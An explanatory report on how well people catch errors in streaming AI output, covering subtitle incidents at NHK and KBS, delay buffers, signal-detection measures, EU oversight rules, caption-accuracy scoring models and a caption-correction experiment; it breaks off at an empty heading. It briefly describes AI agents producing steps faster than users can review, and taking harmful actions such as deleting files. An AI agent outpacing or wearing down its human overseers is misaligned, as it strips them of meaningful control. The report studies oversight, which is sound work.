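# How well people catch errors in AI output as it streams

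## What does a person do when monitoring an AI output live?

Live monitoring of AI output means watching what an AI system produces while it is still producing it, and stepping in when something is wrong. The output may be subtitles under a news programme, a translated voice in a conference headset, one side of a telephone call, or a series of changes to a company's files. Output that reaches its audience or takes effect piece by piece is *streaming output*, and a person who watches it with the power to correct, hold or stop it is a *live monitor*. Organisations expect live monitors to catch the errors that matter. Researchers have rarely tested this directly, and much of the evidence comes from similar work in subtitling, simultaneous interpreting, and laboratory tasks in which people watch for rare events.

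In February 2025 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, closed a streaming service because of a place name. According to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), which reproduces a Jiji Press report, the service made English subtitles from the audio of NHK's international English channel and ran them through Google's translation software, so that online viewers could read them in other languages in real time. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's notice *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022) reports that NHK added Ukrainian in March 2022. The service then had nine languages and ten versions, because Chinese was offered in two scripts.

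On 10 February 2025, NHK's 4 p.m. news covered China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States and mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. An employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles used China's name for them, reading "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". NHK ended the subtitles in all nine languages that day, the Japan News reported in an article archived in the AI Incident Database as *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). Two days later NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, cited "the issue of unstable translations" and called the service inappropriate for NHK.

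The service carried a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete. When staff reviewed the previous week's subtitles, they soon found similar mistakes from the preceding four days, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a translated Yahoo Japan report. The subtitle that the employee saw was therefore probably not the first such error to reach the public. The news reports don't mention anyone whose job was to read the translations before or as they appeared. Checking them all would have been a large undertaking, because ten versions running around the clock produce 240 hours of subtitles a day, and every shift would have needed someone who could read each of the nine languages.

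### Four settings

*Live captions* show speech as text on the screen, in the speaker's language or another. A person monitoring them listens to the speech, reads the captions, and compares the two. On 2 April 2026, the South Korean public broadcaster KBS used AI captions when it streamed the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission on YouTube. When mission control said "Roger, roll, pitch", the software mistook "pitch" for an English swear word and displayed the Korean equivalent (The Star, *South Korean TV under fire over profanity glitch in AI subtitles*, 2026). KBS apologized and blamed the similar sound of the words (Star News Korea, 2026).

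A monitor would need very different knowledge to catch the KBS error and the NHK error. Any Korean reader could see that a profanity did not belong in a launch commentary. The NHK subtitle was fluent Chinese and used the usual Chinese name, so only someone who could read Chinese and knew NHK's own usage would have reason to object.

*Machine interpreting* translates a speaker's words for listeners in the room or online, as synthetic speech or subtitles. At a technology conference in November 2026, the interpreting company Barotune let the audience choose a subtitle language by scanning a QR code (EconoTimes, *Barotune Provides Live AI Multilingual Subtitles at DMTS 2026 Conference*, 2026). A person monitoring such an event has to know both the speaker's language and the audience's, so each subtitle language may need a separate monitor.

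*Voice agents* are programs that hold a spoken conversation, for instance on a customer-service line. A reply takes effect as soon as the caller hears it, and the caller then responds to it, so one wrong answer can affect the rest of the call. Voice agents may use the same speech recognition as captioning products. Meta offers a single model, Muse Voice Transcribe, to developers of voice agents, live transcription and captions (Stasimioti, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe for Multilingual Transcription*). The model transcribes speech as it arrives, separates the speakers and detects when one of them has finished a turn. The same transcription error could cause a wrong caption in one product and a wrong reply in another.

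*AI agents* use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and much of their output consists of actions. An agent may edit or delete files, move money or publish private data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an agent's supervisor would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other components, and the content it produces. Unlike a captioner, who can compare text with speech, the supervisor has no single source to compare all this with. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The paper is a position paper based on earlier studies of automation, with no experiment of its own, and it concludes that agents generate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

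### Three powers

What a monitor can achieve in any of these settings depends on what the system allows them to do on seeing an error.

Correcting an error before release protects the audience most, because the audience never sees it, but the output has to wait for the person. Some agents pause to ask permission before a step, which gives the user as long as they like to think. Mitchell and colleagues write that in practice, people approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

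Correcting an error after release limits the damage. KBS removed the profanity from the recording of its livestream, where "Roger, roll, pitch" now appears in Korean phonetic spelling, but this did not help people who had watched the launch live. How much a late correction helps depends on the output. A supervisor can restore a deleted file if a backup exists, and a caption corrected within a few seconds may still reach most of the people it misled. Correction helps less when an agent has already posted a confidential document in public.

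Stopping the stream demands the least precision because the monitor only has to know that something is wrong, not how to correct it. It is also the bluntest intervention because it removes correct output along with the errors. NHK's decision to stop its subtitles over a Chinese one also left Thai and Portuguese readers without subtitles. For a deaf viewer, a stopped caption stream may be worse than a flawed one. An agent stopped midway can leave a job half done, with records deleted from one system but not yet added to the next.

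### Latency and the delay buffer

*Latency* is the time between the source event, such as a spoken word, and the output that the audience receives. Some latency is unavoidable. A speech recogniser has to process a word, and often the words after it, before it can output a final spelling, and a translator may have to wait for a verb at the end of the sentence. A *delay buffer* is extra latency that the operator adds to give the monitor time to act before release.

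The length of the buffer determines which errors a monitor can correct in time. Suppose a caption arrives every 5 seconds, and a monitor needs 3 seconds to check it and another 8 to correct it if it is wrong. An isolated error then requires an 11-second buffer. If the next caption is also wrong, it arrives at second 5, but the monitor can't start on it until second 11 and finishes at second 22, so it requires a 17-second buffer. A third error in a row requires 23 seconds. After correcting it, the monitor is 18 seconds behind and gains only 2 seconds with each clean caption, so catching up takes nine clean captions.

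A longer buffer helps the monitor get through such clusters, but it doesn't give them more working time overall. In this example, once more than one caption in four needs correcting, the monitor falls further behind every minute, however long the buffer is. A longer buffer also makes the audience wait. Captions that trail the picture by 20 seconds are hard to follow unless the broadcaster delays the picture and sound too, and callers would hang up on a voice agent that paused that long before each reply.

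An editor with a finished document can slow down for a difficult passage, look up a name, and reread a paragraph when a later one casts doubt on it. A live monitor has to keep up with the speaker or the machine. By the time a later sentence shows that a caption was wrong, that caption has gone, and new ones may pass unread while the monitor types a correction. When monitoring agents, the material can be even harder to revisit because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, it is spread across several components that may change or disappear. Publishers do not always have finished text reviewed, even when they could. Nikkei Asia's *Automatically generated content policy* exempts automatic translations from the editorial review that its English articles go through, although editors could review the translations at their own pace.

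### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to flag

Measuring how well a monitor performs takes at least two numbers. Suppose a stream contains 100 segments, 10 of which are wrong, and the monitor flags 6 of the wrong segments and 9 of the 90 correct ones. The *hit rate*, the share of errors that the monitor flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct segments that the monitor flags as wrong, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The monitor misses four errors, and more than half of the 15 flags are mistaken. In a live stream, each mistaken flag takes up time while other segments go by.

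The hit rate depends both on how well a monitor can tell wrong segments from correct ones and on how much evidence the monitor needs before flagging one. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates these two factors. As *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains, every segment gives the monitor some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as an odd word, a mismatch with the sound, or a name that looks off. Wrong segments give more evidence on average, but wrong and correct segments overlap, since some errors look fine and some correct segments look strange. The monitor flags any segment whose evidence exceeds a certain threshold.

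*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. *Criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold. The usual model assumes that the evidence in each group follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. Both quantities then follow from the two rates by way of the function z, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of that curve. A share of 50% gives z = 0, a share of 60% gives about 0.25, and a share of 10% gives about −1.28. So:

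d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ [0.25 − 1.28] ≈ 0.5

A d′ of 1.5 means that the average wrong segment looks 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious to this monitor than the average correct one. At a d′ of 0, the monitor would be guessing. A c of 0 would put the threshold for speaking up midway between the two averages. This monitor's threshold is half a standard deviation higher, so they speak up only when the evidence is fairly strong and let doubtful cases pass.

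Now suppose that the monitor's hits drop from 6 to 4. The hit rate alone cannot show why, and two quite different changes would produce it:

| | Errors flagged (of 10) | Correct segments flagged (of 90) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original performance | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More reluctant to flag | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Less able to tell errors apart | 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the monitor still tells good segments from bad about as well as before but has become more cautious about flagging. An employer might change that with new instructions, or by making it clear that a false alarm carries no penalty. Skinner and Giesbrecht mention that experimenters have used instructions and rewards, among other things, to shift the criterion. In the last row, the monitor has lost much of the ability to tell good segments from bad, so encouragement to flag more would mostly add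 false alarms. More time per segment or a better view of the source would be more likely to help.

Skinner and Giesbrecht raise this distinction because studies of attention over long watches have often recorded only detections. They add that when false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can't fall much further, so a more cautious observer looks the same as a less able one. A captioner who corrects only blatant errors could easily have that few false alarms.

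Calculating both rates also requires knowing which segments were wrong, including those the monitor let through. NHK learned of its earlier mistakes only by going back over old subtitles. Measuring a hit rate for live work requires a similar search, or errors that the tester planted.

### What EU law expects of the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the EU AI Act's rules for human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a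 "stop" button or something similar. The safe-state requirement addresses the problem of stopping a system when a job is half-finished.

Article 14 also expects overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. In signal detection terms, a person with this bias might require a lot of evidence before flagging anything. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

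The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch or the minimum time they must have to act. Mitchell and colleagues object that such governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Many streams are also outside the duty's scope. The high-risk fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, but not subtitles on a news channel.

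None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. They were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in the second. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators cite unprepared national authorities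 and the late arrival of technical standards, which were meant to give providers workable ways of meeting requirements such as effective oversight.

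## Which errors count as consequential, and how are they scored?

A hit rate counts every error the same. If a caption monitor corrects nine missing commas and lets one wrong casualty figure through, the hit rate is 90%, but the audience still has the wrong figure. To judge how well a monitor protects an audience, we therefore need a scale for how much each error matters. Subtitling researchers have built several, and translation graders have others. An assessor applies these scales afterwards, working through a recording with a transcript and no time pressure. They fit captions and machine interpreting well but need some adjustment for AI agents.

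### Counting wrong words

The simplest measure is *word error rate*, or WER. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, give the formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words the speaker said. A program can calculate it from a caption file and a correct transcript quickly enough to score every file.

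WER gives every word the same weight, however. Suppose a pharmacist says, "Well, do not take these with alcohol." A caption that drops either "well" or "not" is missing one word in seven, a WER of 14%, but dropping "not" turns the sentence into dangerous advice.

Real captions show the same problem on a larger scale. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, describe a speaker who took 25 words to say that you have to try to put out a good performance. The subtitle dropped 11 words of padding, such as "I mean" and "kind of", and changed one other word, so its WER is 48%, although it lost nothing a viewer would miss. In another example, a speaker said that the big question was "the US and whether it's about to slip into recession". The subtitle left out "the US and", so the recession seemed to threaten the UK, which the speaker had just mentioned.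 This misleading subtitle is missing only 3 of 24 words, so its WER is 12.5%, about a quarter of the harmless subtitle's.

Word error rate (WER) usually ignores punctuation, even when it affects meaning. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) gives the example of "Where is the best spot to hide something? In plain sight?" and "Where is the best spot to hide something in plain sight?" The two versions mean different things, but their words are the same, so the WER is zero.

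In 2012 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, began a two-year project in which broadcasters compared captions with the audio word for word, aiming for a 95% match. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen report that only 19% of the 265 programmes reached that target. Broadcasters objected that the test penalised captioners for condensing fast speech to make it readable.

### Grading errors by what they do to meaning

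The *NER model* puts a human judgement about meaning into the formula. Pablo Romero-Fresco, a subtitling researcher at the University of Vigo in Spain, developed it for *respeaking*, a way of making live subtitles in which a captioner repeats the speech, punctuation included, into speech-recognition software. The formula is:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

Here N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deduction for *edition errors*, where the captioner harmed the meaning by omitting, adding or rewording something. R is the total deduction for *recognition errors*, where the software transcribed something incorrectly. Fully automatic captions have no captioner to edit them, so essentially all their errors are recognition errors.

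An assessor sets the transcript beside the captions and marks every difference. The assessor then decides whether each difference cost the viewer any information. Dropping "you know" doesn't, so it counts as a correct edition and carries no deduction. Every other difference gets one of three grades, shown here with examples from Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker:

| Grade | Deduction | Effect on the viewer | Example |
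|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | Can still follow the meaning | A missing capital letter or apostrophe |
| Standard | 0.5 | Loses an idea, or sees obvious nonsense | "Halloween" appears as "hell of even" |
| Serious | 1 | Receives a false meaning that makes sense | A 15% cut in public spending appears as 50% |

The assessor grades *idea units* rather than single words. An idea unit is a stretch of speech with one verb phrase and a single intonation contour, usually about seven words long. If the captions leave "this morning" out of a sentence about where a fire started, the error counts as minor because viewers still learn about the fire. If they leave "last night" out of "The rain started last night", the error counts as standard because viewers learn almost nothing from the remaining words.

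Oddly, grading by idea units can deduct more for omitting part of a sentence than for omitting all of it. A caption that leaves out three of a recipe's nine ingredients loses 0.75 points for three minor errors, while one that leaves out the whole sentence loses only 0.5. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker defend this by arguing that viewers who get no recipe can't follow an incorrect one.

Serious errors differ from the others in that viewers don't recognise them, because they can appear correct, according to GALMA's *Respeaking*, a guide from the Vigo research group behind the model. A monitor, like any reader, can see that "hell of even" is wrong, but would also have to hear the speech to object to "50%". Yet Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker note that, for lack of time, many companies' everyday quality checks looked only at the subtitles, with occasional spot checks against the audio. Such checks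 would mostly find errors that viewers can see for themselves.

Live monitoring in general needs a slightly wider definition. A *serious error* is one that gives the audience a credible but false meaning or causes a harmful action. The second condition covers errors such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, which is harmful even though it may mislead nobody.

Captions must score at least 98% to be acceptable under NER. The figure came from viewer tests in the European project DTV4ALL, and Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen cite later studies in Canada and Poland that supported it. Canada's regulator has required 98% on a Canadian version of the model since 2019. Each broadcaster must have certified assessors score two programmes a month, according to Romero-Fresco and Fresno's *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*.

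NER and WER can lead to opposite conclusions about the same captions. *The quality of automatic and human live captions in English*, a 2023 slide deck by Romero-Fresco and Fresno, scores several clips both ways. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed an English interview with a WER of 19.1%, which sounds unusable, but an NER score of 99.9%. On an English speech, an older speech recogniser did better than Whisper on WER (3% against 3.8%) but worse on NER (98.9% against 99.7%).

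### Scoring translated output

When captions also translate, an interpreter rewords everything, so editing can no longer be distinguished from error. The *NTR model*, which Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker introduced in 2017, replaces E with T, the deduction for translation errors. These are errors of content (something missing, added or wrong) or of form (grammar, terminology or style). The deductions and the 98% threshold are the same as in NER, but the two higher grades are renamed major and critical. Errors of form can be minor or major but not critical. An error of form that changes the meaning in a believable way counts as an error of content. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker give the example of a subtitle that writes "Third World War" in lower-case letters in a programme about developing countries.

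They demonstrate the model on a student's live Spanish subtitles for a narrated passage of the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. The subtitles had 162 words and four errors:

- The narrator says that the warden "deprived us of his company", but the subtitle says "you left". This is critical and costs 1.
- A whole sentence is missing, which is major and costs 0.5.
- One word is an unnatural calque from English. This is minor and costs 0.25.
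- The software misheard the first word of "Fort Hancock", a name that had appeared correctly just before. This is also minor and costs 0.25.

The deductions total 2, so the score is (162 − 2) / 162, or just under 98.8%. That is 7 on the model's ten-point scale, and the written verdict is that the quality is good.

Translation companies and researchers often use a different system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or *MQM*. It combines a catalogue of error types with severity levels, and users can set the weights. A common choice is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. In NER and NTR, a critical error counts only 4 times as much as a minor one. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker consider MQM useful for translation in general but say that it doesn't account for the demands of subtitling.

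### Two streams with the same score

Two invented caption streams of 500 words each show how much the weights matter. Stream A has 20 minor errors, such as missing apostrophes and "a" for "the". Stream B has 5 serious ones, perhaps a wrong dose, two wrong prices and two missing "nots". Each error affects one word.

| | Stream A: 20 minor errors | Stream B: 5 serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 20 / 500 = 4% | 5 / 500 = 1% |
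| NER deduction | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| NER accuracy | 495 / 500 = 99.0% | 495 / 500 = 99.0% |
| MQM points at 1, 5 and 25 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 5 × 25 = 125 |

Stream B scores better than stream A on WER. On NER, the two streams are indistinguishable, and both rate as very good. Only the MQM scores match what most viewers would presumably conclude from the transcript, that stream B is dangerous while stream A is only untidy.

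The 98% threshold is looser still. A 1,000-word passage can lose 20 points and pass, so it can contain 20 serious errors if it has no others. At 135 words a minute, that is one believable falsehood about every 22 seconds.

Nobody has reported captions quite like that, but real systems have shown a milder form of the problem. In 2018, Romero-Fresco and Fresno tested Microsoft's and Google's speech recognition on 58 minutes of programmes from the British broadcaster Sky. Google's captions had more errors, about 28 a minute against 21, but only 1% of them were serious and 19% standard, compared with 2% and 33% of Microsoft's. That works out to about 0.3 serious errors a minute for Google and 0.4 for Microsoft. They concluded that Google's captions were less likely to cause comprehension problems. Microsoft nevertheless got the higher NER score, 96% against 95.5%, because Google's many small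 errors outweighed its lower rate of serious and standard ones.

Defenders of NER reply that the percentage was never meant to be used alone. A full assessment also includes written comments on matters outside the formula, such as delay and speed, and an overall conclusion. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker write that where the conclusion and the percentage disagree, the conclusion represents the quality of the subtitles. An assessor could therefore give stream B 99% and still reject it.

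That describes the model fairly, but not necessarily how people use it. A regulator that sets a 98% minimum is enforcing an accuracy rate. AI-Media, a large captioning company, advertises accuracy of over 98%, and its customers see that figure without an assessor's comments. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker concede that in practice the focus is usually on the accuracy rate. Their film example shows how much weight a comment may carry. In the comment, the assessor names the critical error and regrets it, but still calls the subtitles good.

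### Three ways to make serious errors count

An organisation could set a limit on serious errors alongside the overall score, for instance no more than one in half an hour. Stream A would then pass and stream B would fail. The rule is easy to explain, and it stops a captioning company from offsetting a wrong dose with accurate punctuation. However, serious errors are rare, so a ten-minute sample may contain none by chance.

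Steeper weights would keep everything in one number. If NER kept its 0.25 for a minor error but used the MQM ratios, a standard error would count as 1.25 and a serious one as 6.25. Stream A would still score 99.0%, but stream B would drop to 93.75%, and a 1,000-word passage could pass with at most three serious errors. However, scores would depend much more on individual judgements. If one assessor calls an error minor and another calls it serious, their scores for a 500-word sample differ by 0.15 percentage points under the present weights. Under the steeper weights they would differ by 1.2 points, more than half the distance between a perfect score and a fail.

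A more ambitious approach would weight each error by its expected harm, which is the chance that someone acts on it multiplied by the damage if they do. NER's serious grade doesn't distinguish between a wrong percentage in a budget report and the same error in a flood warning. The two earlier incidents suggest that error grades can also miss harm altogether. The name "Diaoyu" in NHK's Chinese subtitles referred to the right islands. Under NTR, an assessor might well treat it as wrong terminology, an error of form with a deduction of at most 0.5, but the error ended a service in nine languages. Few viewers can have believed the swear word in KBS's launch captions, which rules out NER's serious grade, but KBS had to apologise.

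Weights of this kind suit agents particularly well, because the damage from an action depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. But someone has to estimate the harm beforehand, and the estimate depends on who is affected. For example, a wrong departure time matters much more to someone with a ticket than to most of the audience.

According to Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, regulators and subtitling companies in the UK and Australia have already adapted their NER scores to account for subtitle speed and for subtitles that cover important parts of the picture. These regulators and companies could add a limit on serious errors in the same way.

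### How automatic captions score

Automatic captions averaged 95.7% on NER in the 2018 Sky test and 96.3% in two American tests in 2020 and 2021. Human captioners scored 97% in the Sky test, where they did badly on two sports clips, and around 99% in the American tests. Automatic captions first reached the 98% threshold consistently at two broadcasters in Canada, where 52 of 55 samples met it in 2020–2021. Romero-Fresco and Fresno report that staff at these broadcasters gave the software local names, reviewed its mistakes, or loaded newsroom scripts before a programme.

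By 2025 Lexi, AI-Media's automatic captioner, was passing without that help. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen gave it a certification test designed for human respeakers. They used ten English and ten Spanish clips, mostly lessons, talks and interviews, with one celebrity podcast in each language to test the limits. Lexi averaged 98.56% in English and 98.26% in Spanish. Excluding speaker-labelling errors raised the averages to 99.03% and 98.77%.

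Despite these averages, Lexi consistently had trouble when several people talked quickly and informally. The English podcast scored 97.37%, or 95.3% with speaker labels included. Three of the four hardest Spanish clips scored below 98% even without speaker labels. With them, the group averaged 97.18%, and Lexi failed the top level of the Spanish test. The assessors graded most wrong speaker labels as minor but acknowledged that many could have been graded as standard, which would have lowered the scores further. In an interview or a debate, a wrong label can attribute one person's opinion to another.

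Leaving speaker labels aside, 89.2% of Lexi's English errors were minor, 10% were standard and 0.8% were serious. Earlier studies of live captions had found roughly 60%, 35% and 5%. Punctuation caused 65% of Lexi's English errors, but most of the standard and serious ones came from misrecognized words. Combining the severity shares with the 99.03% average gives roughly one serious error in 3,600 words, or one every 27 minutes at 135 words a minute. The threshold allows one every 22 seconds. This rough estimate comes from ten clips and probably rests on only a few serious errors.

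The same figures show that the NER score captures little of what a live monitor contributes. About 79% of Lexi's deductions in English came from minor errors and about 3% from serious ones. A monitor who caught every serious error and no others would raise the score from 99.03% to 99.06%, while a software update that halved the minor errors would raise it to about 99.4%.

Other tests have produced much lower scores. *Using ASR Tools to Produce Automatic Subtitles for TV Broadcasting* (Davitti, Sandrelli and colleagues, 2024) tested two speech recognisers on their default settings, using ten minutes of an English talk show and ten minutes of a comedy film dubbed into Italian. All the results were below 98% on a scoring model that combined NER and NTR, though English scored higher than Italian. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) scored automatic captions for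 70 clips of American television, produced by AppTek, a company that supplies US broadcasters. The captions averaged 94.34%, and only 4 of the 70 clips reached 98%. The captions that the broadcasters had shown, most of them probably from human captioners, did little better, averaging 95.28%, with 11 clips reaching 98%.

Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap between Lexi and AppTek. Thompson's assessors followed American guidelines that date from when stenographers typed the captions and are strict about speaker labels, punctuation and sound descriptions. The software and the programmes also differed. A NER percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows who did the scoring, which conventions they followed, and what kind of speech was captioned.

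### Do assessors agree?

Trained assessors usually arrive at similar totals. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, ran a large study of live subtitles, assessors' scores were only 0.1 percentage points apart. Ten people who tried NTR differed by an average of 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, or about 0.12 percentage points, and mostly disagreed about style. In Canada, Romero-Fresco trained 21 assessors, 10 of them deaf or hard of hearing, and the trial concluded that trained assessors produce reliable results.

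Close totals are weaker evidence that assessors agree than they look, because serious errors change the score so little. In a ten-minute sample of 1,500 words, a gap of 0.1 percentage points equals 1.5 points of deductions. Two assessors would differ by that much if one rated two errors as minor and the other rated both as serious. In a stream with only one or two serious errors, they could disagree about all of them and still report excellent agreement. Comparing their lists of serious errors would be a better test.

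Assessors disagree partly because they have different ideas of what captions are for. Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality*, found that some assessors treat captions as a record of speech and forgive a missing comma after "however". Others expect proper written language, partly for deaf viewers who read English as a second language, and deduct 0.25 each time. Such errors are so common that this choice can noticeably change a score even when the serious errors are scored the same way.

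### Do viewers agree?

Romero-Fresco contributed to most of the research on NER, so independent tests with viewers are especially valuable. Arroyo Chavez and her colleagues at Gallaudet University, which serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students, compared viewers' opinions with four caption metrics: WER, a weighted version of WER, and ACE and ACE2, which automatically estimate how important each wrong word is. They left NER out because its American version was still in development.

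In their pilot study, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched 20 short clips without sound. Sixteen had the captions from the original broadcast, and four had professional captions that were about 99% accurate. Viewers' ratings of the broadcast captions correlated only weakly with WER (−0.26, where −1 would be a perfect match) and even more weakly with the weighted version (−0.15). The professional captions averaged only 5.28 out of 7, or "good". For two of those four clips, half the viewers said they had noticed errors. In signal detection terms, these were mostly false alarms. A larger study with 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and 17 hearing ones, with sound and without delays, also found weak correlations overall.

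Two years later, Thompson and colleagues, from the same university, tested NER as well. Their 216 participants gave 4,832 ratings of clips with broadcast or automatic captions. Each kind appeared both in step with the sound and with a delay. For the captions in step with the sound, the correlations between metric and average rating were as follows:

| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
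| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The sign differs because a high WER is bad and a high NER score is good. NER predicted viewers' ratings about as well as WER in both columns, even though it took hours of expert grading. All three metrics worked much less well for automatic captions, the kind a monitor of AI output would watch. Viewers rated automatic and broadcast captions almost equally, but the automatic ones scored much better on WER and the broadcast ones slightly better on NER. An earlier Polish study, cited by Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, found that NER scores matched viewers' impressions well.

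NER's grades may still be useful. Viewers' ratings are a reasonable test of whether captions are pleasant and easy to follow, but they can't test the serious grade. If a caption wrongly says that spending fell by 50%, a deaf viewer has no reason to mark it down. Thompson and colleagues also asked viewers how much they had understood, but caution that this is not the same as quizzing them on the content. Someone who believed a false caption would probably report understanding it perfectly. A proper test would ask viewers what the speaker had said and compare their answers with the transcript.

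Viewers rated broadcast captions 5.09 out of 7 on average when the captions were in step with the sound, but 3.66 with their original delays, which averaged about 8.5 seconds. A two-second delay lowered the rating for automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81. Unless the picture and sound are delayed too, holding captions back long enough for a monitor to correct them could reduce viewers' satisfaction more than the errors do, since viewers wouldn't notice the serious errors that the delay helped to remove.

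### Can software do the grading?

NER takes too much expert time to cover more than a small sample of a broadcaster's output, so Romero-Fresco and his colleagues tried to automate it. Their first attempt used 300 graded examples and succeeded 40% of the time, according to the 2023 slides by Romero-Fresco and Fresno. It handled minor errors well but sometimes missed the distinction that matters most for consequential errors, between standard errors, where meaning is lost, and serious ones, where meaning changes.

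Further work led to *NER Buddy*, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Romero-Fresco and colleagues tried rewording their questions, but the software still couldn't tell standard errors from serious ones. It could once they replaced "standard error" with "nonsensical information" and "serious error" with "misleading information". In a preliminary test, its ratings matched those of human graders on 27 of 42 minor errors, 38 of 51 standard errors and 10 of 12 serious errors. The result for serious errors is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

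On real broadcasts, rather than individual examples, the software at first found far too many errors, partly because it counted the respeakers' deliberate condensing as mistakes. With automatic captions from an older speech recogniser, its scores were 6.29 percentage points below human scores. With newer recognisers, whose captions had fewer errors, the gap narrowed to about half a point. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 900 errors that people had graded, and the gap shrank to between 0.05 and 0.25 points.

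Some of NER Buddy's remaining mistakes came from a lack of context. In one clip, a teacher at a whiteboard said that she was "not a good drawer", and the caption read "not a good draw". NER Buddy rated this error as serious because it gave the caption a new meaning. Anyone who could see the whiteboard would have rated it as minor. The software also marked multiple errors where a sports captioner had left out 87 words of commentary, although broadcasters often tell captioners to do this so that viewers can watch the match.

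The models in these tests date from 2023, and current ones are much more capable and can process images and sound. Thompson and colleagues mention later work in which specially trained language models agreed substantially with human NER assessors on automatic captions. But a small gap between two overall scores proves little about whether software, or a person, found the serious errors. NER Buddy could match a human total of 98.13% while missing a serious error, if it deducted the same one point in total for four harmless commas.

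## How many errors do people catch when correcting live AI captions?

The most direct evidence is a German experiment in which groups of three people removed about a third of the wrong words from automatic captions. For *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) recruited 75 hearing native speakers of German, most of them computer science undergraduates. Sixty corrected captions in these groups, and the other 15 watched the same video without captions for comparison.

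The video was an animated science programme lasting 10 minutes and 14 seconds, with a professional narrator who spoke clearly at 135 words a minute. The researchers ran the soundtrack through ten speech recognisers and picked an average transcript, with a WER of 9.3%. The transcript's words appeared one by one, in step with the sound, in a document that all three editors could change. The editors couldn't pause the video or talk to each other. The researchers told them to correct wrong words and ignore punctuation and capital letters.

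Five groups tried each of four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | What the three editors did | WER afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Corrected wherever they liked | 6.2% |
| Delayed | Heard the sound 0, 10 and 20 seconds late | 6.5% |
| Chunked | Took turns on successive pieces of text | 6.3% |
| Mixed | Two took turns, and the third proofread 10 seconds behind | 5.8% |

The average was 6.2%, and the differences between arrangements were small enough to be due to chance. Every group improved the captions, with the best group removing 44% of the errors and the worst 20%.

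Correcting the captions took effort and made the video harder to follow. On a standard questionnaire, editors rated their workload at an average of 44.4 out of 100, compared with 13.4 for people who only watched. Editors also answered fewer questions about the video correctly, averaging 4 against 5.5. When asked how well they had followed the content, 33 editors said not at all, 14 said partly, and 9 said they had followed it.

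### Errors per minute

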